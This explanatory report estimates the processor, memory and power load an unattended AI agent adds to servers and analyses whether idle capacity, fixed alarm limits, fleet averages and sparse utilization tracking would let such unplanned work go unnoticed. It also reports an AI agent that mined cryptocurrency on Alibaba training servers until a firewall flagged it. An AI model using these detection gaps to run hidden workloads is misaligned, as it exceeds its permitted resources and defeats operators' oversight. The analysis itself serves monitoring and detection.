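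Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing*, found that an idle Intel server fitted with accelerator cards drew 54 percent of its maximum power and an idle AMD server drew 66 percent. The ratios were similar for production servers at a British research data center. The sample is small and the machines do scientific work, but their idle draw, as a share of maximum power, is about three times that of the servers in SPEC's 2026 list. An operator can learn an idle server's power draw more reliably by metering it than by relying on the benchmark.

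Low idle power is also a poor guide to power at moderate load. In December 2025, Dell tested two versions of one server on consecutive days. At 40 percent load, the first drew 712 of its 932 full-load watts, or 76 percent, according to SPEC's *Dell Inc. PowerEdge R7725* (2026). The second drew 532 of 883 watts, or 60 percent, according to SPEC's other result. The linear model predicts only 52 percent at that load for a server that idles at 20 percent of peak, so it can badly underestimate a modern server's power at partial load.

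Regulators could increase idle power draw by setting targets for power instead of work. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) examines a proposed French rule that would require equipment to draw at least 55 percent of its maximum power on average. In test data for 137 server configurations with 2023 processors, those with power management on were much more likely to miss the threshold, so an operator could comply by turning it off. Under the linear model, a server that idles at 60 percent of peak power would pass without doing any work, while one that idles at 25 percent would have to average 40 percent utilization.

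### When a new server uses more power than an old one

Bizo wrote that recent generations of servers deliver energy savings only at average utilization of at least 20 to 30 percent. Early benchmark results suggested that servers launched in 2024 needed to run well above 50 percent utilization to have a substantial advantage over the previous generation, though they compared much more favorably with machines more than five years old.

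Uptime Institute (2026) reported in May that the top 2025 servers were up to 200 percent more efficient than their 2021 equivalents, doing up to three times the work for the same energy. AMD servers improved most at 50 to 75 percent utilization, and Intel servers did best above 75 percent, but few enterprise servers average close to those levels. Uptime Institute's *Intel makes major play in server efficiency* (2025) attributes most of the decade's gains to putting more cores in each processor, and warns that a new server can be less efficient in practice than an old one if its owner configures it badly or gives it too little work.

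Suppose an old server draws 60 watts idle and 400 at peak, and a new one can do three times as much work but draws 200 watts idle and 800 at peak. At 10 percent utilization, the old server draws 94 watts. The same work would use 3.3 percent of the new server's capacity, and the new server would draw 220 watts. Replacing each old server with one new one would therefore raise power use at any load below the old server's maximum.

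If one new server instead replaces three old ones that each run at 30 percent, power falls from 486 watts to 380. At full load, it falls from 1,200 watts to 800. The company saves this power only if it combines the workloads when it replaces the machines, but it may be short of memory or reluctant to put three important programs on one server.

### What an idle hour costs

Electricity is only part of the cost of an idle server. *The Case for Full Throttle Computing*, a May 2010 paper by IBM researchers Moreira and Karidis, estimated that a typical US data center costs $0.26 an hour per kilowatt of installed computing equipment when the servers are idle and $0.33 when they are fully busy. These figures cover the servers, the staff who manage them, the building, the power and cooling equipment, and electricity. Only the electricity cost rises with utilization in this estimate, which assumes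 that an idle server uses half as much electricity as a busy one.

The $0.07 difference is half the electricity bill of a fully busy kilowatt, and $0.19 of the idle cost is fixed. If idle servers drew only 20 percent of their full-load power, as the best did in recent tests, an idle hour would still cost about $0.22 at the same prices.

Useful work costs much more at low utilization. A server at 10 percent utilization costs about $0.27 an hour but does only a tenth of the computing it could, so one fully busy hour's worth of work costs $2.67. The same work costs $0.59 at 50 percent utilization and $0.33 at 100 percent.

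IBM sold large servers, and Moreira and Karidis used these figures to argue for consolidating work on larger machines. But the finding that fixed costs dominate does not depend on these figures alone. Fan and colleagues calculated that building a data center would cost more than powering it for ten years at 85 percent of its power capacity. Prices have changed since 2010, so the ratio of $0.26 to $0.33 is not a current estimate.

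Moreira and Karidis also proposed filling spare capacity with low-priority work and charging only for the extra electricity, since the owner has already paid for everything else. By the same reasoning, a program nobody planned for would add little to the electricity bill, and the people who run the servers may not see that bill. Fuchs and colleagues cite a 2014 NRDC estimate that the IT department pays for the data center's power in only a fifth of organizations.

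## How much load would an unattended AI agent add?

An AI agent that reaches its language model over the internet usually keeps less than a third of one processor core busy on average. On a 64-core server, that adds less than half a percentage point to CPU utilization. An agent whose model runs on the server itself needs far more, often tens of gigabytes of memory and many cores that stay busy while the model produces text.

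### The two parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can't open a file or run a command by itself, so an ordinary program, which engineers often call the harness, does that for it. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes the harness as the software that assembles the model's input, calls the model and runs its tools.

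The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a record of everything done so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request, such as to run a test or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

The model and the harness can run on different machines. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents commonly call a remote model but run their tools locally, because a competitive model needs a lot of hardware. The harness needs much less hardware. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran seven harnesses on a single 16-core computer with 61 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor.

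### When the model runs at an outside provider

In this arrangement, the server mostly waits. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured 3,549 steps by agents handling simulated retail customer service, where a step is one call to the model and the work around it. The agents waited a median of about 2.7 seconds for each reply, then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. At that rate, 1,000 simultaneous conversations would keep only 2 to 15 cores busy. Sreenivasa checked this estimate by running up to 400 simulated conversations at once on a desktop computer. The measured load, scaled up to 1,000 conversations, was about 4 to 9 cores.

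A step that followed a realistic wait used 1.9 to 4.7 times as much processor time as the same step run immediately after the previous one. Sreenivasa suspects that the processor had lowered its clock speed and that its caches no longer held the program's data. Tests that run an agent's steps back to back can therefore underestimate its load.

Customer service agents use tools that need little computing power, while coding agents also run other people's software. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 144 software engineering tasks, using a machine with 24 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. In the 33 tasks that used a remote model, the agent used an average of 13.2 percent of one core, or about 0.6 percent of the machine's total processor capacity.

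Its memory use varied much more. The harness used about 185 megabytes, and tools such as test suites raised the total to between 197 megabytes and 4 gigabytes, often for only a second or two. Zheng and colleagues calculated that if each agent needed room for a peak of 2 to 4 gigabytes, the machine could hold only 32 to 64 agents, and its processors would still be less than 36 percent busy.

Some of that memory stays occupied after the work stops. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding run in which memory use peaked at 469 megabytes, then settled at about 150 while the agent waited for the model, with CPU utilization near zero.

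#### Browsers and searches

Web browsers and local searches raise the load. *TrEnv-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured six agents, each in its own small virtual machine. One that fixed bugs in code used 0.8 seconds of processor time in a 36.5-second run. Another, which collected and summarized blog posts through a browser, used 56.8 seconds of processor time in a 193-second run.

Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on a cloud virtual machine with 24 virtual processors and 216 gigabytes of memory. Average CPU use was 14 percent for web search, 22 percent for coding and 86 percent for answering questions from a local collection of Wikipedia passages. These must be percentages of one core, since CPU use in the question-answering tests peaked at only about one or two cores. The question-answering agent used much more CPU because it searched the collection on the machine itself,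 and it kept up to 98 gigabytes of search index in memory.

The table compares average loads, with the CPU percentages for Huang's agents calculated from their processor time and running time.

| Measurement | Agent's work | Average CPU use, as a share of one core | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreenivasa | Retail customer service | 0.2–1.5% | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | Fixing bugs in given code | 2% | 95 MB |
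| Huang and colleagues | Choosing products in a browser | 7% | 1.1 GB |
| Zheng and colleagues | Software engineering | 13% | 185 MB before tools run, peaks up to 4 GB |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | 14% | 13 GB |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding | 22% | 2–73 MB on average, tools only |
| Huang and colleagues | Summarizing blogs with a browser | 29% | 1.2 GB |
| Choi and colleagues | Answering questions from a local index | 86% | Up to 98 GB |

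Choi and colleagues measured memory use only in the containers that held the tools, which explains how their figures for coding agents could be lower than the figure for Claude Code's harness alone.

Larger fleets show similar idleness. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports on the isolated environments in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs agents. Over one week, about 90 percent of them used no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they had requested. Those requests may have been larger than necessary. But *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) studied more than 100 agent environments on a commercial platform and found them mostly idle too, with sharp spikes when tools ran.

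#### What the averages leave out

Most tool calls are short, but a few last a very long time. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a week of records from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, covering 3.2 million users. The median tool call took 166 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for a call to the model. The mean tool call took 16.7 seconds, because some builds and terminal commands ran for minutes. For the Claude sessions in *TraceLab* (2026), the 4.9 percent of tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 92 percent of all tool time. A long call doesn't necessarily keep the processor busy, since the command may be waiting for a network or have stalled.

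The average also depends on how fast the model replies. An agent that computes for 0.4 seconds and then waits 2.6 seconds for a reply keeps a core 13 percent busy. If the provider halves the wait, the same agent finishes sooner but keeps the core 24 percent busy while it runs.

An unattended agent may also have nothing to do. Copilot's agent works through a user's request and then waits for the next one. If nobody sends another request and no schedule or other program restarts the agent, its harness occupies some memory but uses almost no processor time.

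A single agent also gains little from a server's many idle cores. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 recorded command-line tasks on a desktop processor. Excluding the time spent generating text, the median task took 11.1 seconds with one core and 10.7 seconds with eight.

The largest loads come from programs an agent starts. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) measured coding agents on a shared research cluster, where users submit large computing jobs. Agents accounted for 29.1 percent of processor core-hours and 42.7 percent of graphics processor hours in the paper's comparison. An agent that starts a simulation on 40 cores adds a 40-core load, even if its harness needs only a hundredth of a core.

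### When the model runs on the server

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that it learned in training. In a dense model, generating each token takes all of them. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a dense model with 70 billion parameters occupies

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB.

This is far more than a processor's caches can hold, so the processor has to read all 35 gigabytes from main memory for every token. If the memory can deliver 200 gigabytes per second, the maximum speed for a single stream of text is

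200 ÷ 35 = 5.7 tokens per second.

A server that generates several texts at once can use each reading of the model's parameters for all of them, which increases total output but does not make any one text generate faster.

Real systems fall short of this maximum. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) calculates that a well-optimized program on a server with two Intel Xeon processors reached about 221 gigabytes per second, roughly half the nominal rate. At half of 200 gigabytes per second, the 70-billion-parameter model would produce fewer than 3 tokens per second. The customer service agents in Sreenivasa's tests received replies of about 100 tokens, which would take 35 seconds to generate at that speed.

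Adding cores would not help much, because memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a typical processor at a trillion arithmetic operations and 50 gigabytes of memory traffic per second. A 4-bit model needs only 4 operations for each byte it reads, so the processor would use a fifth of its arithmetic capacity. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on an older two-socket server in which four processes per socket reached over 80 percent of peak memory bandwidth.

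The operating system counts cores as busy even while they wait for memory, so a model running on 16 of a server's 64 cores would add 25 percentage points to CPU utilization while it generated text. That is more than a hundred times the average load of Claude Code with a remote model.

The model also has to process its input before it can reply, and the speed of this step is limited mainly by arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, each input token takes 140 billion operations. The customer service agents sent a median of 6,900 tokens per call, so a processor that performs a trillion operations per second would need about 16 minutes to start its first reply. Later calls would be faster, because the software can reuse its results for text it has already processed. Server processors with special circuits for matrix arithmetic are also much faster than the one in this example.

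#### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component, the router, selects a few of them. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) illustrates this with a router that chooses two experts out of eight. The computer reads only the selected experts and the parts of the model that every token uses. But the whole model still has to be in memory, because the next token may use different experts.

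Anyone can download and run Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the open-weight model in Adiletta's tests. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The table compares it with the dense model and a hypothetical trillion-parameter model, all at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Data read per token | Maximum speed at 50 GB/s | Maximum speed at 200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
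| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 35 GB | 35 GB | 1.4 tokens/s | 5.7 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 33 tokens/s | 133 tokens/s |
| Hypothetical, 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion used per token | 500 GB | 15 GB | 3.3 tokens/s | 13 tokens/s |

A small mixture-of-experts model could therefore run at a useful speed on an ordinary server with about 20 gigabytes of spare memory, including some room for the text it is working on. It would probably be less capable than the largest models, so an agent using it might fail at longer tasks. Larger mixture-of-experts models are much harder to fit in memory. The system that achieved 221 gigabytes per second ran a large one at about 16 tokens per second, but it used a graphics processor for part of the work.

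If a graphics processor holds the whole model, the server's ordinary processors again mainly run the harness and tools. Claude Code used only 7.6 percent of one core in the 111 tasks that Zheng and colleagues ran with a model on a local graphics processor. Tools can still take most of the running time. In Raj's tests, searching a large document collection took more than 80 percent of the running time, while running code took 25 to 38 percent on a system with an Intel processor.

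### Why idle processors overstate the room for an agent

Suppose a host has 64 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Its CPU utilization is 10 percent, and its virtual machines have reserved 95 percent of its memory. The host has 57.6 cores' worth of idle processor time, enough for more than 400 coding agents like the ones Zheng and colleagues measured with a remote model. But only 25.6 gigabytes of memory is free. If each agent needs room for a 4-gigabyte peak, six will fit, and together they will use about 1 percent of the host's processor time. More would fit if their peaks came at different times, but the harnesses alone would fill the free memory at about 138 agents.

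The dense 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on this host, but the smaller Qwen model would if nothing else needed the space. Measured memory use on corporate servers is often high, but discardable cache and unused memory inside existing virtual machines can still leave room for an agent.

Many enterprise servers have no graphics processor or other AI accelerator, so a large model would run very slowly on them even if their processors were idle. An agent that uses a remote model avoids this problem but leaves most of the idle capacity unused, because it spends its time waiting for the provider and more idle cores would not shorten the wait.

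## Does spare capacity make the extra load harder to see?

An extra workload is a program that a server's owner did not plan for or no longer supervises. Spare capacity makes such a program less likely to cause problems that would lead someone to find it. An operator can still detect it by comparing each server's CPU readings with that server's past readings, which is easier on a quiet, steady server than on a busy one.

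An operator can notice an extra workload if a reading changes, such as the server's CPU utilization or power draw, or if other work slows down, such as a website that has to share the processor. The operator can learn of a slowdown without monitoring, because users complain.

### One server in a fleet average

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and one of them goes from 10 to 60 percent utilization. The fleet average rises by

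50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 percentage points.

Nobody could pick out that change in a fleet average. Utilization on IBM's corporate servers was about 3 points higher in weekday working hours than at weekends, so the ordinary weekly cycle moves the average 60 times as far. Averages over small groups are more useful, because the same extra load moves the average of 20 servers by 2.5 points.

A fleet average is much better for detecting a change that many machines share. If a forgotten program added 2 points to each of the 1,000 servers, the average would rise by 2 points, while the random variation of individual servers would largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 8.75 points on each server, the average of 1,000 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.28 points.

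Large operators use this effect to find very small changes. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used for seven years to find tiny performance losses on its production servers. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues) describes how Meta tests new software before release for losses that are sometimes as small as 0.01 percent. Meta can do this because it can repeat a test or observe the same software on a great many machines. An operator looking for a single forgotten program on a payroll server has nothing to average across.

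### A server against its own past

A server's baseline is its normal pattern of load. In the IBM study, the standard deviation of a server's readings within a day averaged 8.75 points. Measured against that, a 50-point rise is

50 ÷ 8.75 = 5.7 standard deviations,

while a 2-point rise is 0.23 of one. A language model that kept 16 of a server's 64 cores busy would add 25 points, or 2.9 standard deviations.

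Most servers vary less than that. The exponential curve that Birke and colleagues fitted implies that a 50-point rise would exceed three standard deviations on about 85 percent of servers, and a 2-point rise on about 7 percent. These percentages are calculated from the curve and are not detection rates, since the researchers did not add programs to any of the servers. Also, a server already 60 percent busy cannot rise by 50 points.

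In *Temporal Dynamics and Security Assessment of SRT Protocol*, Koysha and Sönmez (2026) tested alarms on a nearly idle video streaming server. Its CPU utilization, recorded every second, averaged 1.41 percent with a standard deviation of 0.58 points. They then sent it six floods of network traffic, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. The next day, an unexplained spike took utilization to 97.7 percent, making seven events in all.

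An alarm set at 10 percent detected six of the seven floods, missing one that peaked at 5.0 percent. An alarm set at 3.16 percent, three standard deviations above the server's own average, detected all seven. The 5.0 percent peak was more than six standard deviations above this server's average, but the same rise would be only 0.4 of a standard deviation on a server whose readings had a standard deviation of 8.75 points.

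The more sensitive alarm scored seven out of seven, but the server had also exceeded the alarm's limit before the floods, reaching 4.2 percent in the preceding half hour. Over about three days, 378 readings exceeded the limit. The floods also appeared mainly as short peaks. Utilization averaged 2.15 percent over the 57 minutes that contained all six, compared with 1.81 percent in the half hour before, so a tool that kept only hourly averages would have recorded a rise of about a third of a percentage point. The server was a laptop with a two-core processor, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to a company's machines.

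An operator may be unable to explain even a very large change in a reading. Koysha and Sönmez could not establish the cause of the 97.7 percent spike. They list outside traffic, a backup and an automatic software update among the possibilities.

#### How many servers have a usable baseline?

In *Seagull*, Poppe, Amuneke and colleagues (2020) studied tens of thousands of database servers that Microsoft managed for its cloud customers. They wanted to schedule backups for quiet periods, so they needed to know which servers had predictable loads. They used five-minute averages of CPU load from one month in 2019.

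About 42 percent of the servers had existed for three weeks or less, and the researchers excluded them for lack of history. Another 53.5 percent were older and stable, meaning that a server's average load predicted its actual load well enough at least 90 percent of the time. Only 0.2 percent followed a daily or weekly pattern without also being stable, and 4.2 percent followed no pattern. So about 92 percent of the servers with enough history were stable.

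This is encouraging for an operator who wants to compare servers with their own past, though cloud databases may be steadier than a typical company's mix of programs. But "stable" allows for a fair amount of movement, because a reading counted as correctly predicted if it was no more than 5 points above the average or 10 points below it. A steady 2-point rise could easily fit within that range, although a 50-point rise lasting several days of the month would break the pattern.

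Poppe and colleagues found that using the previous day's load as the forecast was about as accurate as machine learning. But the previous day is a risky baseline for finding extra workloads. A new program that runs steadily produces a difference on its first day, but from the second day its load is in both the forecast and the new reading, so the difference disappears. The operator also needs readings from before the program started, because if a server has run a forgotten job since its first week, its entire history looks normal.

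### Why a fixed limit flags the wrong machines

A simpler alarm uses one fixed limit for every server, such as 50 percent utilization, and goes off when any server passes it. If a fleet of 1,000 servers followed the curve fitted to IBM's servers, about 59 would average above that limit because of their normal work. If an extra program raised one more server from 10 to 60 percent, the operator would have about 60 servers to investigate, only one of which was running the extra program.

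An alarm triggered by short-term readings above 50 percent would be worse. Birke and colleagues report that over 40 percent of servers had a daily peak above that level, even after leaving out the busiest 5 percent of the day. In a data center with 1,000 servers, more than 400 would set off the alarm on a normal day.

The same limit would also miss many large changes. A program that added 30 points to a randomly chosen server would have only about a 26 percent chance of pushing it from below 50 percent to above. About 68 percent of servers would stay below the limit, and the remaining 6 percent would already be above it. Low utilization does help conceal the program here, because a lightly used server can take on a lot of extra load before it reaches the limit.

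Other research on large clouds describes similar problems. *BSODiag* (2025), a study of server outages, attributes false alarms to thresholds that operators set from experience, and says that repeated alerts about the same failure can hide important ones. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) warns operators to expect alarm settings to become less accurate as the data change.

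Setting a separate limit for each server reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If minute-by-minute readings followed a normal distribution, 0.135 percent of them would be more than three standard deviations above average by chance. That is about two false alarms per server per day, or 1,900 a day for 1,000 servers. To cut that to one a day across the fleet, the operator would have to raise the limit to about 4.8 standard deviations, or 42 points above average on a server with a standard deviation of 8.75. A 50-point rise would still set off the alarm, but the 25-point rise from a language model would not.

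*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) found the same trade-off with more sophisticated detectors. Lower thresholds produced many more false alarms, which can wear out the engineers who respond to them, and very high thresholds missed real anomalies.

### What longer averages can recover

An operator can find a smaller rise by averaging more readings. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation of their average is

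standard deviation of one reading ÷ √(number of readings).

When individual readings have a standard deviation of 8.75 points, the average of 172 readings has a standard deviation of 0.67. A 2-point rise is then three standard deviations, so about three hours of minute-by-minute readings would be enough to detect it.

But readings a minute apart are rarely independent. A server that is busy at 10:00 is usually still busy at 10:01, so the second reading adds little information. If the correlation between neighboring readings is 0.9, the operator needs about 19 times as many readings as if they were independent. The table shows how long a steady rise takes to reach three standard deviations of the average, assuming the operator already knows the normal level exactly.

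| Rise in utilization | Independent readings | Correlation of 0.9 between neighboring minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 28 minutes | 9 hours |
| 2 points | 3 hours | 2.3 days |
| 0.2 points | 12 days | 7.5 months |

The last row is roughly the load of a coding agent with a remote model on a 64-core server. Detecting it would take seven and a half months of readings, but the server's regular work would change by more than the agent's load in that time. Average utilization on IBM's servers rose by about 4 points in two years, or about a sixth of a point a month. At that rate, ordinary growth over seven and a half months would add about six times as much load as the agent.

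#### Daily and weekly cycles

Cycles in load make averaging harder because they don't cancel out the way random variation does. The average load from Monday to Wednesday will differ from the average from Friday to Sunday even if nobody has added a program. The operator has to compare periods that cover the same parts of the cycle.

Comparing a server's load with its load at the same time on other days can make a rise much clearer. For example, a server's load might swing smoothly between 5 percent at night and 25 percent in the afternoon, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over the whole day, the load's standard deviation is about 7.7 points, so a 10-point rise is only 1.3 standard deviations. Compared with the same time on other days, the rise is 3.3 standard deviations. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) illustrates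 this with a cyclic signal in which a fixed limit would miss an anomaly during a low phase, but a method that allows for the cycle finds it.

However, this leaves fewer readings to compare. A month of history contains only four or five Monday mornings, and a year contains only 12 month-end payroll runs.

The operator also can't assume that work at night is suspicious. *The Case for Time-Shared Computing Resources* shows a week of CPU readings from March 2025 for two groups of servers, each with more than 1,000 machines, at the French cloud provider OVHcloud. Load was only modestly higher during the day than at night. The researchers infer that much of the computing was not for people using websites. On servers like these, a program that runs around the clock would run alongside plenty of legitimate work at night.

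When several servers do the same job, the operator can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing them. If ten web servers share the traffic evenly and one consistently runs 5 points above the other nine, the daily cycle can't explain the gap, because all ten have the same cycle. Google's monitoring system in *CPI^2* (2013) uses a similar idea and estimates normal behavior from many copies of the same job. Many company servers can't be checked this way because no other server does the same job.

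### When other programs slow down

Spare capacity most clearly affects response times. The table uses the M/M/1 queueing formula to estimate the response time for a request that needs 10 milliseconds of processor time, before and after an extra workload adds 5 percentage points to utilization.

| Utilization before | Response time before | Response time after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 ms | 11.8 ms | 6% |
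| 30% | 14.3 ms | 15.4 ms | 8% |
| 50% | 20.0 ms | 22.2 ms | 11% |
| 80% | 50.0 ms | 66.7 ms | 33% |
| 90% | 100.0 ms | 200.0 ms | 100% |

The same program adds 0.7 milliseconds on the quietest server in the table, which users are very unlikely to notice. On the busiest server it adds 100 milliseconds, and users may well complain.

The model has one core and puts the extra work in the same queue as the requests. On a server with dozens of cores, a program that occupies one usually leaves many others free, so at low utilization the delay would be even smaller than in the table.

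Servers can take on a large extra load without responding more slowly, as Microsoft found with its Bing search engine. In *PerfIso*, Iorgulescu, Azimi and colleagues (2018) added processor-intensive batch jobs to servers that answered search queries. Average CPU utilization outside peak hours rose from 21 to 66 percent, but the slowest responses, which Microsoft cared about most, took no longer. An operator would almost certainly have noticed the extra load from CPU readings, but would have had no reason to suspect it from response times alone.

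But Microsoft had to restrict the batch jobs to get this result. Its software constantly checked how many cores were idle and took cores away from the batch jobs whenever too few were. On servers with 48 logical cores, keeping 8 idle was enough. The software also limited the jobs' memory and network use and kept them off the disks that held the search index. Iorgulescu and colleagues warn that unmanaged competition for resources can severely slow responses.

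Average utilization doesn't show very short bursts of work. In several Bing services under heavy load, as many as 15 threads (separate streams of work within a program) became ready to run within 5 millionths of a second. If another program had taken all the idle cores, some of those threads would have had to wait. An extra workload that takes every core it can get may therefore cause complaints even on a server with low average utilization, but an agent that mostly waits for a remote model probably won't.

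Programs can also slow each other down without competing for processor time. *CPI^2* describes interference through shared processor caches and memory buses, against which Linux had few defenses. Two programs on separate cores of a mostly idle chip still share some of these caches and buses. A language model running on the server's own processors could fill the memory. It also reads its parameters from memory repeatedly, so it could slow other programs that need the same memory bandwidth, even if half the cores were idle.

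A low average doesn't protect a server at its busiest times either. More than 15 percent of IBM's servers spent at least 72 minutes of the day above 80 percent utilization. By the M/M/1 formula, 5 more percentage points of utilization during those minutes would lengthen response times by at least a third. A few of SAP's hosts had severe contention for processor time even though the average across hosts was low. Uhlig and colleagues note that operators typically limit contention to 10 percent for critical workloads, and the worst hosts often exceeded that limit. An extra program on one of those hosts could do harm that wouldn't show up in the regional average.

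The streaming server is a rare case in which researchers measured both the load and its effect on the service. During the six floods, its CPU readings peaked at between 5.0 and 26.2 percent, but the rate of requests to resend lost data stayed between 13 percent below normal and 4 percent above. Koysha and Sönmez conclude that someone watching only the stream's own statistics would not have noticed any of the floods. They had only 3 to 10 quality readings for each flood, so they could have missed a brief disturbance.

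### Ten watts in an 8-kilowatt rack

An extra workload also uses electricity. Take a server that draws 200 watts when idle and 400 at peak. By the linear power model, 5 more points of utilization add

200 W × 5% = 10 W.

A rack of 20 such servers draws 8 kilowatts at peak, so the extra 10 watts are about 0.1 percent of the rack's peak. At the 2007 electricity price that Fan and colleagues used, those 10 watts would cost $8 a year before cooling. Even a 50-point rise in utilization would add 100 watts, or 1.25 percent of the rack's peak.

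Normal work changes a rack's power draw far more than the extra load does. Racks of 40 servers in Google's web search service varied between about 45 and 98 percent of their peak power. In an 8-kilowatt rack, the same relative swing would be more than 4,000 watts.

An operator could look for the difference by predicting power from CPU readings and checking for electricity that the readings don't explain. Fan and colleagues' predictions for groups of a few hundred servers were accurate to within 1 percent, after they allowed for network equipment. For 400 of the servers in the example at 10 percent utilization, 1 percent is 880 watts, so 10 unexplained watts would be too small to distinguish from the error. The method also can't reveal an ordinary program, because the CPU readings already include its processor time.

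A power meter on each server is much more sensitive than one on the rack. At 10 percent utilization the example server draws 220 watts, so an extra 10 watts would be a 4.5 percent rise. The same extra load may also add more watts on a lightly used server than on a busy one. By Fan and colleagues' curved formula, going from 10 to 15 percent utilization adds about 14 watts, while going from 80 to 85 percent adds 7.

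### Weighing the two effects

Suppose a program would use half of a server's processor time if that much were available. On a server that is 10 percent utilized, the CPU reading rises to 60 percent, and other programs may run almost as fast as before. On a server that is 80 percent utilized, the reading can rise by 20 points at most, and all its programs compete for processor time. Spare capacity therefore makes the extra load more visible in the CPU reading, though the load slows other programs less.

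Idle capacity is most likely to hide extra work at a company that checks CPU readings only after something goes wrong. Such a company would discover the program by accident mainly if it slowed down an application, and low utilization makes that much less likely. Fixed limits don't help much, since the program can use a great deal of processor time before it reaches them.

Spare capacity is least likely to hide extra load at a company that records each server's load and compares it with the same hours in earlier weeks. A sustained rise to 10 percent is obvious on a server that has stayed near 2 percent for a year, but the same 8-point rise could be mistaken for a slightly busier week on a server that moves between 40 and 90 percent every day.

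Much of this is inference, including the reasonable expectation that fewer user complaints lead to fewer discoveries. IBM's researchers measured how much servers vary, Microsoft's measured response times under a large extra load, and Koysha and Sönmez tested alarms on one small machine. None of them left an unannounced program on a company's servers and recorded how long it took anyone to find it, or whether a complaint or a monitoring reading led to the discovery.

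Average utilization alone also cannot give the probability of detection. On a server that stays at 10 percent all day, the standard deviation is almost zero, so a 5-point rise is easy to see. A server that runs at full load for 2.4 hours each night and is otherwise idle has the same average but a standard deviation of 30 points, so the same rise looks small unless someone examines the idle hours separately. The probability also depends on how much load the program adds, how often the monitoring tool takes readings, and whether anyone follows up on a change.

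The amount of spare capacity hardly affects how easy it is to notice a single agent that uses a remote model. The agent adds about 0.2 percentage points to the utilization of a 64-core server. By the M/M/1 formula, that increases response times by 0.2 percent when the server is at 10 percent utilization and by 1 percent when it is at 80 percent. Users would be unlikely to notice either increase, so a company that doubled or tripled its average utilization would still be unlikely to find the agent through complaints about speed.

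## Who watches the readings, and how has unauthorized work been found?

More than half of the data center operators in a 2023 survey did not track how busy their servers were. Companies might still notice unauthorized work because they also monitor network traffic, bills and asset inventories. When an AI agent mined cryptocurrency on training servers in Alibaba's cloud, a firewall gave the first warning.

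### How many operators track utilization

*Tools to watch and improve power use by IT are underused* (Donnellan and Dietrich, 2024) reports on an online survey that the Uptime Institute ran in July 2023. More than half of the 349 respondents did not track server utilization, and 52 percent did not track average server power. Fewer than a third could calculate how much work their servers did for each unit of energy.

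Even with a random sample of 349, the 52 percent could be off by about 5 points, and this sample was not random. People who answer a survey about IT efficiency probably care about it more than most, so the real share that tracks nothing may be higher. But the respondents also included colocation providers, which usually cannot see inside their customers' servers, and leaving them out would probably lower the share.

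Only 46 percent of 212 respondents set a utilization target for their servers. The share was 60 percent among 40 facilities with more than 10 megawatts of IT capacity and 43 percent among 168 smaller ones. With only 40 large facilities, the size of that gap is very uncertain.

In its annual survey, Uptime asks a narrower question, whether an organization collects server utilization data for corporate sustainability purposes. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share collecting it fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025. *Why are operators collecting less sustainability data?* (Judge, 2025) gives this as a fall of 9.7 percent, which is the four-point drop as a share of the 2024 figure. With 600 to 700 respondents a year, a four-point change could easily be due to chance.

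In the newest survey, from April and May 2026, 37 percent of respondents again said they tracked server utilization. Without colocation providers, the share was about 42 percent. By comparison, 87 percent of all respondents tracked power consumption. Collection of most other metrics had recovered, and Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, suggest that new processors and AI workloads may have made utilization harder to track.

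In North America, 44 percent of operators collected server utilization data, compared with 35.5 percent in Europe. Europe has stricter reporting rules for data centers, but those rules do not cover server utilization.

### What the European Union asks for

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers whose IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Each year, operators must report their energy and water use, renewable energy, reused heat, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The preamble mentions "power utilisation", but operators don't have to report the share of time that processors are busy.

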